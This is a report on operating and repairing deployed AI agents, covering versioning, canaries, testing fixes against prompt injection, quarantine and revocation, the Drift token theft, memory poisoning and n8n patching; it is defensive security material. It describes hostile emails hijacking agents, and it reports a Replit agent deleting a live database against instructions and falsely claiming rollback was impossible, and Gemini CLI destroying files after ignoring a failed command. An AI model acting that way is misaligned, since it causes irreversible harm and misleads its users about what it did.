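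AWS does offer this for one of its agent products. According to AWS's *AgentCore harness versioning and endpoints*, every update creates a new version containing the model, instructions, tools, memory settings and limits, which nobody can alter afterwards. Other programs reach the agent through an endpoint, a named address that points to one version. The default endpoint moves to the newest version automatically, but one the customer created, such as "PROD", stays on the same version until someone moves it.

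This protects customers from untested changes, but it can mislead someone counting repairs. If a maker fixes the agent in version 3 but "PROD" still points to version 2, people are still using the flawed version. A customer should count an agent as repaired only when the endpoint in use points to the fixed version.

### Releasing a change in stages

A loop that corrects 300 agents in an hour can break them just as quickly if the record is wrong. In 2024, one faulty CrowdStrike file crashed millions of computers. Google's *Canarying Releases* attributes most of the company's incidents to releases of new software or settings. Google therefore gives a change to a small group first, called the canary, and compares that group with the rest before going further.

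If a bad release fails on 20% of the requests it handles, but handles only 5% of all requests, the overall failure rate is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%.

For agents, AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP03 Implement agent behavior versioning and rollback capabilities* recommends starting a new version on 5–10% of traffic. Suppose the retailer's support agent answers 3,000 emails on a Monday and the new approval rule applies to a random 5% of them. An employee then has 150 replies to check. At 60 an hour, that takes two and a half hours, and checking all 3,000 would take 50. The retailer learns while the backlog is still small that applying the rule to every email would require at least six more people, or that it needs a different fix.

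Choosing the right measurements matters as much as the size of the group. Google advises picking a few that reflect problems users would notice, at most about a dozen, because too many cause false alarms and operators then ignore the process. For the support agent, these could be the time to reply, the share of replies that employees reject and the number of customers who write again. Google also warns against comparing figures from before and after a change. Replies may be slow on a Monday for reasons unrelated to the new rule, so the canary should run alongside unchanged agents during the same hours.

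A canary of whole agents also has to resemble the rest. If a large company tries the rule on 15 of its 300 agents, and all 15 answer routine questions during office hours, the trial won't reveal that another agent sends power-cut warnings at night. The company would do better to include a few agents of each kind.

Some agents are in the middle of a job when the change arrives. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic avoided interrupting work in progress when it updated a research tool whose agents work for long periods. The company kept the old and new versions running side by side and gradually moved traffic to the new one.

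If the measurements get worse, the system should return to an earlier version automatically. AWS sets a target of under five minutes for this and tells teams to rehearse the procedure every quarter, since one that nobody has run for six months may no longer work. It also recommends returning to a version that the team has marked as good, since the previous version may be only an hour old and no better.

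This is a problem when the change is a security fix, because the version marked as good is probably the one with the flaw. If approval creates a backlog and the system automatically switches approval off, the retailer's replies speed up again, but the danger returns. A safer fallback would be a third version, prepared in advance, in which the agent drafts replies but cannot send them.

Testing a fix on 5% of agents leaves the other 95% exposed in the meantime. AWS's *AGENTREL08-BP01 Establish consistent configuration management practices* therefore recommends releasing routine changes gradually, but releasing changes immediately when the current settings are already causing serious trouble. It also recommends an alert when copies of an agent are running different versions, which often means a rollout stopped halfway or somebody forgot a manual override.

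A canary is a good way to find out whether a fix breaks useful work, but it provides little evidence about whether the fix stops attacks. If one email in 10,000 is hostile, the retailer's 150 trial emails have only about a 1.5% chance of including one.

### Pinning a model version or following updates

The record's settings include the model version, and the customer has to decide how precisely to specify it. Developers can usually request a model by a general name, such as "gpt-4o", or a dated one, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". The general name can later refer to a different model. Using the dated name, which always refers to the same model, is called pinning. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) treats failure to pin as a fault in itself, because an application's behaviour can then change without any change to its code.

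On Foundry, Microsoft lets customers move to each new default model version when it appears, move only when the current version expires, or refuse automatic upgrades. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default. An agent whose owner has refused upgrades stops working the day its model is retired.

Changes can also reach customers who haven't deployed anything. InfoQ (2026) reports on an August update to Microsoft's model router, which selects a model for each request. For customers who had kept the default settings, the update added two models they had never tested and removed four they might have been using. Customers who had restricted the router to a chosen list got no new models unless they added them.

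Pinning avoids such surprises, but it also delays fixes. Suppose a new model version is easier to hijack through email. Agents pinned to the old version avoid the problem. But if a later version resists hostile emails much better than any before it, those agents miss the improvement until someone upgrades them.

Evidence from open-source software suggests that many developers wait too long to replace a retiring model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, collected code changes on GitHub in which developers moved away from models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were retiring. An estimated 82% of these migrations came after the shutdown date, and the median migration came 39 days after it. Not all of the late applications had broken. Among the late changes checked by hand, 40% were repairs to a working service, and most of the rest were planned changes that mentioned no breakage. But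 some failures were hard to notice, such as an application for identifying dog breeds that kept answering "Golden Retriever" to everything.

Longer notice seems to help. At least 86% of migrations were late when Anthropic gave between 60 and 76 days for three of its older models, compared with 13% when OpenAI gave a year for one of its services. The OpenAI figure covers only that service, and leaving it required rewriting code, which may have encouraged people to plan. Kim also found the model's name written directly into the source code in 94% of migrations, where a configuration loop couldn't have changed it. Agents took more work to migrate than simple chat applications, with a median of 63 added lines compared with six. Only 4.5% of developers' descriptions of their changes mentioned any kind of evaluation. Agents on a hosted platform may do better because the vendor can move them to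 a new model itself, but the customer may not have tested them on it either.

Any change of model can lose correct answers. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured how often models that judge search results went from right to wrong after an update. With one of the prompts, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct answers, and moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. Returning to a familiar model is therefore not automatically the cautious choice.

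Pinning makes most sense for an agent like the retailer's if a named person has to test each new version by a deadline. An agent that nobody looks after is probably better off following updates, since its maker won't be there to move it to a new version. Whichever the customer chooses, it has to set all its tools the same way. Turbot, which makes software for enforcing cloud settings, warns customers who pin a model with its tool to turn off Microsoft's automatic upgrades as well, because otherwise the two "will fight each other".

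### Testing whether a fix worked

When the loop reports that approval is on, it has confirmed the setting but not whether an attack now fails. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* warns that a single successful test is not enough to confirm that either.

The earlier calculation for 300 unsuccessful attacks works for a test of any length. If n independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate, p, is the value at which the chance of that result falls to 5%:

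**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n**

With 300 trials the bound is close to 1%, as before, and bringing it down to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

That result applies only to the configuration the tester used. The same email may succeed against another maker's agent, which has different instructions and tools. Testing 6,000 distinct configurations 300 times each takes 1.8 million runs. Even then, if attacks had a 1% chance of success on every agent, about 294 agents would pass all 300 trials by luck. To be 95% confident that every agent that passes has an attack success rate below 1%, the tester would need about 1,164 trials on each, or nearly 7 million in total.

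A large vendor could afford the computing. If each run took ten seconds, 100 machines would finish 1.8 million in about two days. It would cost more to prepare 6,000 safe copies of the agents, with invented customer records and mailboxes that can't send anything to real people.

Testing a sample takes less work but only estimates the average success rate of an attack. The vendor could attack 300 randomly chosen agents once each. If no attack succeeded, it could conclude that the average success rate across all 6,000 agents was probably below about 1%. But an average of 1% could mean that 60 agents leak records every time they are attacked and the rest never do.

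All these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble future attacks. Sending one hostile email 300 times, as in the earlier example, doesn't meet that condition. Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* that, when testing any change to an agent, repeating a task reduces random noise but doesn't add independent tasks. They also point out that a test loses its value once developers have used its results to adjust the system. If engineers rewrite a filter until it blocks all 300 test emails, they need new emails to find out whether it works.

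An attacker who adapts violates the assumption. Suppose only one possible wording in a million gets past a repaired agent. Three hundred random trials have about a 0.03% chance of finding it. But an attacker can study each refusal, change the approach and try again, then send the wording that works to every agent using the same model. That email could succeed nearly every time, even though the tester correctly calculated a bound of 1% for emails like those in the test. Adapted attacks also defeated the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

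Microsoft's advice therefore treats the first repair as provisional. In the first hour, responders block known harmful inputs and restrict access. Over the first day they extend the block to variants of the attack, and over the following days or weeks they correct the cause. After each stage they watch for new failures until the criteria they set in advance for stopping are met.

Fixes that rely on ordinary code are much easier to check. If the platform will not send an email without approval, the tester only needs to check that it refuses unapproved emails, that the agent has no other way to send mail, and that a stranger can't pose as the approver. The tester doesn't need to know how often a stranger can fool the model. A few careful tests can settle each of the three checks for a given version of the platform, and the results apply to every agent that uses the same control.

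### A statistical test for adopting updates

An update can also make an agent worse at its job while appearing to improve it. This is a particular danger when agents write their own updates, for instance by revising their instructions after a conversation that went badly. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, November 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding which of these updates to keep. The procedure would also apply to changes that people write.

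The procedure first freezes the proposed update, so that the version tested is the version deployed. It then runs the update and the current version on fresh tasks. To pass, the update must improve performance by a worthwhile amount on at least one goal the owner named in advance, and it must not fall more than a set margin below a trusted reference version on any protected ability. It must also pass mandatory checks, such as using only permitted tools, however much it improves elsewhere. An update that passes goes to a canary group and becomes permanent only if the results there are good.

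The fixed reference prevents a gradual decline. If the owner compared each monthly update only with the previous one and allowed a loss of one percentage point each time, an agent could lose 12 points in a year without failing a test. When the owner replaces the reference, Lonkar requires testing the new one separately against the old.

Lonkar is mainly concerned that the evaluator, often another model, may give scores that are too high. An evaluator that scores long, polite answers highly might give a better score to an update that makes the support agent wordier and less accurate. The procedure therefore scores a second set of tasks with both the usual evaluator and a more reliable method, such as trained human judges. It estimates how far the usual evaluator overrates the update, makes a cautious allowance for chance, and subtracts both from the measured improvement.

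Lonkar tested this in a simulation of 3,000 campaigns with ten proposed updates in each. Every update was equally likely to be beneficial, with a true effect of +0.25, or harmful, with an effect of −0.10. An update had to show an improvement of at least 0.05 to be accepted. The comparison was a simpler rule that did not correct for the evaluator.

| How far the evaluator overrated updates | Size of each sample | Campaigns where the simple rule accepted a harmful update | Campaigns where the corrected rule did | Beneficial updates the corrected rule accepted |
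|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 52.6% |
| 0.10 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 76.2% |
| 0.25 | 5,000 | 2,997 | 0 | 65.7% |
| 0.25 | 20,000 | 2,997 | 0 | 100% |

The simple rule failed when the evaluator added 0.25, because a harmful update then appeared to have an effect of +0.15. The rule probably accepted a harmful update whenever one was available. About one campaign in 1,024 contains no harmful updates, which would account for the other three campaigns. When the evaluator added only 0.10, harmful updates scored about zero and the simple rule rejected them too.

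The corrected rule accepted none. By the same arithmetic as before, zero harmful campaigns out of 3,000 gives an upper bound of about 0.1%. With smaller samples, however, the rule also rejected many good updates. At 5,000 observations per sample, it subtracted about 0.13 from the first update's score and 0.18 from the tenth's to allow for chance, which left little of a true improvement of 0.25.

The correction also depends on measuring the evaluator's bias on tasks like those the agent handles. In another simulation, the evaluator overrated updates by 0.25, but its measured bias on the second set of tasks was only 0.05. The corrected rule then accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns. Something similar could happen at the retailer if it measured the bias on simple delivery questions but the agent mostly handled disputed refunds.

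Lonkar says the simulation involved no real agent. The simulation shows that the correction works on invented scores when its assumptions hold, and how badly it can fail when they don't. It does not show whether companies could meet those assumptions, given that real support requests come in related groups and change with the season. The procedure also does not protect an agent from prompt injection or detect harm that nobody has thought to measure.

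The amount of data needed is another obstacle. For an agent with three tests and a fairly small improvement to detect, Lonkar calculates that the first update would need about 84,600 observations per test, most of them also scored by the more reliable method, and the hundredth would need about 232,000. These figures are cautious and better statistics could reduce them, but a support team could not have people score that many replies. A simplified version of the procedure could still be useful, but there is little evidence on how any such process performs over time. Ge and colleagues reviewed 355 papers on engineering agents and found that controlled evaluations were common, while evidence from sustained operation was more limited.

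### Why makers bypass the system

Configuration management developed among people who already kept their work in versioned files and were used to having colleagues review it. The maker of the retailer's agent works in a visual builder in a browser, where they change a sentence or add a connector and press a button to publish. If they had to edit a structured file and wait for approval, a five-minute job could take two days, and they might not know how to do it.

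AWS lists manual changes in a web console, without version control, among the common mistakes in managing agents, but gives no figures for how often people make them. They are probably frequent, because the maker hears from customers as soon as the agent gives a wrong answer, while a complete record mainly benefits an administrator who may need it months later. Some changes are also urgent. If the agent is quoting last week's prices, the maker is right to correct it at once, but may then forget to update the record or may never have known there was one.

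The loop then treats the maker's correction as drift and restores the old instructions an hour later, so the agent goes back to quoting the wrong prices. After this happens twice, the maker might ask for the agent to be exempt, or copy it under a new name that isn't in the record.

Customers can reduce this conflict by enforcing less. The retailer could have the loop control only a few security settings, such as approval and permitted recipients, and leave the wording of replies to the maker, as Cfengine corrects one line of a file and ignores the rest. The builder can also save a version automatically each time someone presses publish, as AWS's product does with every update, so that the maker creates the record without learning a new tool. But if the maker thinks the approval rule itself is the problem, they will still have a reason to get around it, even with a more convenient tool.

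## Stopping agents and repairing what they left behind

Correcting agents through a versioned record takes time. If an agent is already sending customers' records to a stranger, someone has to stop it before anyone knows what went wrong. Microsoft advises organisations to have at least one containment step they can take within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, even if they don't yet know the cause.

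Stopping the agent only prevents further damage. Any false notes in its memory, passwords it leaked and refunds it wrongly paid still need attention.

The table lists five ways to stop an agent, from the mildest to the most drastic, as they work on Microsoft's platforms.

| Measure | Who can do it | What stops | What can continue | What evidence survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one tool | The maker, or an administrator through a data policy | One kind of action | Everything else, including reading hostile emails | Memory and logs, but the old settings only if someone saved them |
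| Block | An administrator | People's use of the agent in some Microsoft products | Some agents' work outside those products | The agent and its settings |
| Quarantine | A global, AI or Power Platform administrator | All use of a Copilot Studio agent | An attacker's use of passwords copied from the agent | The agent and its settings |
| Revoke credentials | An identity administrator, or whoever runs the system the agent logs in to | Logins with those credentials | Work that needs no login or uses a different one | The agent, and usually the record of its identity |
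| Delete | An administrator, and in some cases the owner | The agent itself | Effects in other systems, and copies of its notes elsewhere | Often only logs stored elsewhere |

### Removing a tool or blocking the agent

If the retailer's support agent is leaking records by email, the mildest remedy is to remove its email action. The maker can edit the agent and publish it again, or an administrator can block the email connector with a data policy. The policy blocks the connector for every agent it covers, so it might also stop the one that sends invoices.

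The support agent can then still look up orders and draft replies for employees to send. But it still reads strangers' emails, and one of those emails could get it to save a false note or misuse another tool. Whoever removes the tool should first save a copy of the settings, because investigators will need to know what the agent could do during the attack.

If nobody knows which tool the attacker is using, stopping the whole agent is safer. An administrator can block an agent for everyone in the organisation, but the effect depends on where its maker built it. According to Microsoft, a block on a Copilot Studio or Agent Builder agent applies in Copilot, Teams, Outlook and other Microsoft products, while a block on a SharePoint or Foundry agent applies only in Copilot Chat. Microsoft's *Manage SharePoint agents in Copilot Control System* (2025) announced this limit for SharePoint agents, and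 it still applies.

For Foundry agents, Microsoft says in a separate guide that the block also covers Teams. By either account, the agent keeps running elsewhere. If a company has connected a Foundry agent to its public website, blocking the agent hides it from employees, but visitors to the site can still use it.

To stop a published Foundry agent everywhere, an administrator has to switch off the computing resources it runs on. Unpublished agents have no stop button, so an administrator can only delete them. Stopping an agent requires the Foundry Owner role. Global administrators can give themselves this role, but AI administrators have to find the agent's owner or a global administrator, which could be slow at night. If other organisations use the same agent, it stops for them too. Microsoft recommends stopping the agent before telling its owners when there is an active threat, but after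 a routine audit it recommends talking to them first.

In August 2026, Microsoft began a public preview that lets administrators who look after several organisations' systems view and block agents across those organisations from one place (Microsoft, 2026).

### Quarantine

Microsoft explains that makers and users cannot interact with a quarantined Copilot Studio agent, though they can still see it. Because quarantine leaves the agent in place, investigators can examine the instructions and tools that the attacker exploited.

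The administrator needs one of the three roles in the table and the identifiers of the agent and the environment that contains it. The administrator also has to send the command through a program that the company has registered and authorised to quarantine agents. Arranging all this during an attack will take time, so the company should set up the program beforehand and practise on a harmless agent. Each command quarantines one agent, but a program could quarantine 300 in a few minutes if the company's registry holds their identifiers.

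The program should then check each agent's status, because a success code has not always meant that the agent stopped. In February 2026, Microsoft warned that quarantining a classic chatbot, an older type of Copilot Studio agent, returned a success code while the chatbot stayed available. By May, Microsoft had changed the command to return an error for classic chatbots, but administrators still have to stop them some other way.

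The retailer should also send its quarantined agent a harmless test email. Incoming mail starts the agent, so it might still be answering strangers even if employees can't open it.

### Revoking credentials

Quarantining an agent doesn't cancel its logins. If an attacker has copied a database password from the agent's logic, they can keep using it from their own computer. Once the retailer revokes the password, the database rejects it no matter who uses it.

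Many Microsoft agents have their own identity in Entra. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that an agent with a disabled identity cannot get new tokens, the temporary passes that let it into other systems. A token it already holds may keep working until it expires. The identity and its records stay in place for investigators.

Disabling an agent's identity normally requires the Agent ID Administrator role. The agent's sponsor, an employee answerable for it, can also disable the identity but cannot re-enable it, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026) from Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. This division seems sensible because a worried sponsor can act at once, and an owner or administrator can restore the agent if it was a false alarm.

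An administrator can also disable many identities at once, because Entra creates them from shared templates called blueprints. In Microsoft's example, a company has separate sales assistants for different regions and kinds of customer. If they share a blueprint, the administrator can disable them all or cancel one permission for all of them. This is less useful for the 6,000 flawed agents in the earlier example, which belong to many customers and probably don't share a blueprint. Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* notes that when several organisations use the same blueprint, disabling it everywhere can break agents at all of them.

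The broadest option is a policy that stops every agent identity in the organisation from logging in. Microsoft recommends running it in report-only mode first to see what would break, although there may be no time for that during an attack. The policy doesn't cover agents acting on behalf of a signed-in user, which need a separate policy. It also doesn't cover some older Copilot Studio agents that have no agent identity. Microsoft began moving these to agent identities automatically in September 2026.

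None of these measures cancels a password for a system outside Entra. Someone has to cancel it in each system, after finding out what else uses it. If the retailer's agent shares its database login with the warehouse software, cancelling the login cuts both off from the database.

Microsoft is also previewing a policy for inactive agents. It warns the owner after 60 days of inactivity, disables the agent's identity after 90 and deletes it after 455. The policy would not apply to an agent that everyone has forgotten but that still answers email every day.

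### Deletion

Deletion is the worst option for investigators because when an administrator deletes an Agent Builder agent from Microsoft's admin centre, the agent and all its associated files disappear permanently. Microsoft warns that deletion can take up to 24 hours to reach all users. During that time, users may still see the agent in a list, but they cannot interact with it. The delete button works only for Agent Builder agents. Microsoft's *Bots* lists a separate command that a program can send to delete Copilot Studio agents.

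Deleting an Entra identity is easier to reverse, because an administrator can restore it within 30 days. But Microsoft warns that after someone deletes a blueprint, a background process can take hours or days to delete the identities made from it. Reversing those deletions means restoring each identity individually, and the Entra admin centre has no button for this. The audit log attributes the background process's deletions to an application called "Delete Agent Identities Task", which has no ID number. An investigator who didn't recognise the name could mistake it for the attacker's software.

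The retailer should therefore delete its agent only after saving the evidence and deciding that nobody will need the agent again.

### Revoking access for hundreds of Salesloft customers

In August 2025, hundreds of companies needed credentials cancelled at the same time. They used Drift, an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Companies put Drift on their websites and connected it to other systems, including their customer records in Salesforce. These connections used OAuth tokens, which let one service log in to another without the customer's password.

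Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* reports that the attackers got into the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June. They then reached Drift's cloud systems and stole customers' tokens without having to trick the chatbot. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), found that the attackers used the tokens to copy Salesforce data from 8 August until at least 18 August. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

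On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce, and Salesforce removed Drift from its app marketplace. The stolen tokens stopped working without customers having to do anything, whereas a recall that depended on 700 separate organisations would probably have taken weeks. But the revocation came 12 days after the theft began and two days after the last theft Google had dated, so most or all of the copying had already happened.

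Salesloft also told its customers little at first. Its alert on 20 August asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025), so a customer could easily have taken it for routine maintenance. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, learned on 23 August that the theft had affected it (Cloudflare, 2025).

The first revocation also missed some tokens. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had stolen tokens for Drift's email connection too and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection. Larsen and colleagues then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as compromised.

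Cancelling Drift's tokens did not disable the other credentials in the stolen records, so customers still had to replace those. People often paste passwords and access keys into support requests, and the attackers searched the data for them. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all, although it had seen no suspicious use of them, according to The Record. Cloudflare also urged its customers to replace any credentials they had shared with it. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, told firms to disconnect Salesloft's products, replace exposed credentials, check their logs for those ten days and search their support cases for sensitive information.

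The attackers deleted the jobs they had used to extract data, but the logs survived, so customers could still investigate. Customers could not rely on a warning that they were affected. Elastic, a software company, received no such warning, but it investigated anyway and found one exposed email account.

Salesloft announced on 2 September that it would temporarily take Drift offline (Mitchell, 2025, *The SalesLoft Drift Chatbot Is Set to Go Offline*). It later said it had replaced credentials and disabled parts of the product while it strengthened the rest. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that the company had restored the link between its main product and Salesforce by the time its investigators judged the incident contained.

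Salesloft could help revoke so many connections in a day because it held so many customers' tokens in one place, which is also why a single break-in exposed them all.

### Repairing memory and its copies

A false note in an agent's memory may do nothing for weeks. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents. Of the 34 attacks that poisoned an agent's memory or the documents it searches, 31 took effect only when the agent later retrieved the false material. An agent can therefore pass a test just after a clean-up and still fail later, when a particular question leads it to retrieve the note.

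Deleting the original note may not be enough either. Suppose the retailer's agent stores the false refund address from the earlier example and later includes it in a summary of refund policy. Another agent copies the summary into its own memory, and an employee uses the summary to update a help page. Even if the maker deletes the original note, the first agent can still find the address in its summary and the second in its copy.

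The agent may also trust each copy more than the last. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* that information can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. For example, the agent might doubt an address in a stranger's email but trust the same address in a company policy.

If the agent saves 200 notes a day and the attack was nine days ago, restoring its memory from a backup made before the attack would discard about 1,800 notes, nearly all of them genuine. A better method is to restore the backup, add back the genuine notes, and rebuild the summaries from those notes alone. The retailer then has to find and correct every copy of the false information outside the agent's memory.

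This works only if the agent recorded the source of each note and summary. Otherwise someone has to search for the false address, which would find exact copies but miss a summary such as "use the new refunds mailbox". Wiping the whole memory is simpler, and may be better for an agent that has learned little of value.

It is also harder to prove that a repair works than that an attack does. Chen and colleagues explain that a single success proves an attack works, while a repair has to cover every place from which the false information could return. Their review of 683 papers found little evidence on repairing copies, or on whether a repair lasts once the agent starts learning again. The retailer should therefore ask the repaired agent a variety of refund questions, and watch its replies for the false address for some weeks afterwards.

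### Undoing actions in other systems

Some of an agent's actions are easy to reverse, but only if someone has prepared for it. Vanlightly's *Remediation* recommends practices from database design. A system can record each change before making it, keep old versions of data, and store backups that the agent cannot alter. Without these records and backups, people may not know what to reverse or may have nothing to restore.

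An agent that caused damage is often a poor choice to repair it. Vanlightly describes a user who asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works on a computer's files, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked, and its move commands destroyed the files one by one. When the user asked it to undo this, it looked for the files in the folder that had never existed.

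In another case, an agent from Replit, a platform for building software with AI, deleted a customer's live database despite an instruction not to change anything. The agent told the customer that a rollback was impossible. He tried Replit's rollback anyway, and it recovered his data.

Commercial rollback features like Replit's are useful when the damage is in data the platform has saved. They can't recall a sent email or reverse a bank payment. Restoring a whole database also removes any legitimate changes people have made since the backup.

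Retrying a task does not repair the mistake. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, note that many agents can retry a failed task, but that repeating an action after sending a wrong email or refund may make things worse. They add that one job can affect several systems. One may have an undo function, while another has already sent a message or started work that depends on the mistake. If no system can reverse the action, the organisation can only compensate people, for example by paying for a ticket that an agent wrongly cancelled.

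Banks can already cancel fraudulent payments, and social media companies can take down posts. Proposed rollback infrastructure would give many more systems a way to reverse what an agent did, and give people a standard way to request it. For example, the operator of a messaging service could withdraw messages that hijack one agent after another. Two companies could let their agents trade on the condition that a neutral monitor can cancel the deal if someone hijacked one of the agents.

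Reversal cannot undo a physical injury, and businesses may not want to reverse the actions that can be undone. A shop has trouble planning its stock if it never knows which orders will stand. Governments can require reversal in some cases, as US law does by letting consumers dispute fraudulent credit card charges. But someone has to check the requests, or fraudsters could use them to cancel genuine payments. Easy reversal could also make companies careless about supervising their agents, since others would bear much of the cost. Charging those companies part of it might help.

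### Cleaning up after the retailer's agent

Suppose the hostile email with the false refund address reached the retailer's agent on 1 June, and a customer's complaint reveals the problem on the morning of 10 June. By then the agent has a refund tool and has answered about 27,000 emails. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

An administrator quarantines the agent, checks its status and sends it a test email. The support team sends new messages to employees, who will need help handling 3,000 emails a day. The people who run the customer database and the payment system check that no other software uses the agent's logins, then cancel them.

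Before anyone repairs the agent, the team saves its settings, memory and logs. Copilot Studio's audit log has had gaps, so the team also compares older snapshots to see whether anyone changed the settings. The logs may not contain every conversation, because companies often protect customers' privacy by limiting what they store.

The team then searches the agent's activity from 1 June onwards and finds four kinds of damage.

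| What the agent did | What the retailer can do | What it may be unable to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Gave 140 customers the false refund address | Send them the correct address and a warning | Personal details they have already sent to the attacker |
| Sent 12 order histories to a stranger | Tell the customers whose records they were | The disclosure itself |
| Changed 30 delivery addresses | Correct each customer's record | Parcels that have already gone to the wrong place |
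| Paid eight refunds to the attacker | Ask the bank to reverse them | Payments the bank cannot recover |

Restoring the whole customer database to 1 June would undo the attacker's changes to delivery addresses, but it would also erase nine days of genuine orders and updates. The team therefore checks the 30 records individually. In 26 of them, the attacker's address is still there, so the team restores the previous one. The other four customers have since entered a new address themselves, and restoring the old one could send their next parcel to a home they have left.

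In one of the leaked order histories, an employee had pasted a password for the courier's website into a note. As in the Drift case, cancelling the agent's own logins doesn't affect this password, so the retailer has to ask the courier to cancel it.

The team rebuilds the agent's memory without the false address, corrects the other agent and the help page, and issues a new database login that can read orders but not payment details. It also changes the dangerous settings so that the agent drafts replies and employees send them. The administrator lifts the quarantine only after these changes are made. For the next few weeks, a simple program searches every draft for the attacker's address.

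A vendor or large customer could automate the first hour of this work for hundreds of agents, but the rest is much harder. If the same attack had done as much damage through each of 100 agents, people would have to check 3,000 delivery addresses and pursue 800 refunds.

### How little research covers recovery

Researchers have paid far more attention to preventing attacks than to repairing the damage. Truong-Le and colleagues found 452 safeguards and sorted them by purpose.

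| Purpose | Safeguards | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prevent an attack | 247 | 54.6% |
| Detect it | 141 | 31.2% |
| Contain the damage | 48 | 10.6% |
| Correct what the attack changed, for example by cleaning memory | 14 | 3.1% |
| Support recovery afterwards, for example by revoking credentials or notifying people | 2 | 0.4% |

The last figure alone slightly overstates the gap, because cleaning memory and replacing a compromised agent count as correction. Even together, the last two groups make up only 3.5%. The categories are also hard to apply consistently. The two people sorting the safeguards initially agreed on the purpose of about 69% of those they had both identified. The review counts safeguards in published work, so companies may have recovery procedures that it doesn't include.

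Shi and DiFranzo found a similar gap when they examined 63 public sources on agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documents and governance frameworks. Forty of the sources clearly described how an agent uses its tools, but only two, both research papers, clearly described recovery or rollback. Another 38 described it partially, often mentioning rollback without explaining which effects it could undo.

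Only one source clearly explained how a person could challenge an agent's action and have it corrected, and that source was about AI in general. This matters for people such as the retailer's customers, who may not know that an agent changed their address. Shi and DiFranzo chose sources with plenty of technical detail, and one person did the main coding, so the exact counts are uncertain. They measured what public documents explain, so a vendor may have recovery tools that it hasn't described. A customer choosing a platform could ask the vendor to demonstrate any such tools by poisoning a test agent's memory, letting the agent change some invented records, and then repairing the memory and the records.

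## How far organisations deploy and maintain these tools

Outside a vendor's own servers, nearly every repair depends on someone at the customer organisation installing an update, connecting a platform or acting on a finding, and the vendor can't make them do it. Outsiders can rarely measure how much of this work gets done, because most of it happens inside companies. Self-hosted software is a partial exception, because copies connected to the internet often reveal their version number to anyone who contacts them. Researchers can then count how many of those copies still lack a fix.

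### Update rates for self-hosted agents

The most complete counts are for n8n, a German workflow builder that customers can run on their own machines. An n8n server stores the credentials it uses to reach other systems, so an attacker who takes over the server may also get into the company's customer records or cloud accounts.

In November 2025, the security company Cyera found a flaw that let a stranger take over an n8n server without a password, and nicknamed it Ni8mare. n8n released a fix on 18 November, Cybersecurity Dive reports, but took almost two months to disclose the flaw publicly, according to CyberScoop. On 9 January 2026, the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for insecure systems, found that more than 105,000 of over 230,000 servers were vulnerable. About 54% were safe seven weeks after the fix. Some of these were probably new installations that started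 with a safe version, so the share of owners who had updated was lower.

TechRadar's *Thousands of n8n instances under threat from top security issue* (2026) reports that Shadowserver's count of vulnerable n8n servers was down to 59,559 by Sunday. The flaw was in the news, but 45,000 updates in one weekend seems too many, so part of the fall may reflect a change in how Shadowserver identified vulnerable servers.

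A second flaw, which n8n announced on 19 December 2025, gives a better idea of the pace after that. It lets anyone who can log in to an n8n server run their own programs on it. Underhill (2025), in *103K n8n Automation Instances at Risk From RCE Flaw*, reported a starting count of more than 103,000 servers from Censys, a company that scans the internet and sells security tools. Shadowserver still found over 40,000 in March 2026, according to Fixed Intel, a site that reposted the news.

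| When | Flaw | Who counted | Vulnerable servers |
|---|---|---|---:|
| December 2025 | Login needed | Censys | More than 103,000 |
| 9 January 2026 | Ni8mare | Shadowserver | More than 105,000 |
| 11 January 2026 | Ni8mare | Shadowserver | 59,559 |
| Mid-March 2026 | Login needed | Shadowserver | More than 40,000 |

The two flaws affect nearly the same versions of n8n, so the last two rows are roughly comparable. About a third of the vulnerable servers appear to have disappeared from the count in two months. At that pace, the number would halve in three and a half months. Owners had good reason to hurry, because attackers were already using the second flaw. Intel 471's *CVE-2025-68613* (2026) dates the first known attacks to mid-January, when a network of hijacked machines called Zerobot began taking over n8n servers.

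Fixing those two flaws did not keep a server safe for long. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a later Censys study that counted 113,926 n8n servers reachable from the internet. Censys could read the version on 89% of them, and 76% of those, about 77,000 servers, ran a release with at least one critical flaw disclosed since December 2025. A server last updated in January could easily be among them.

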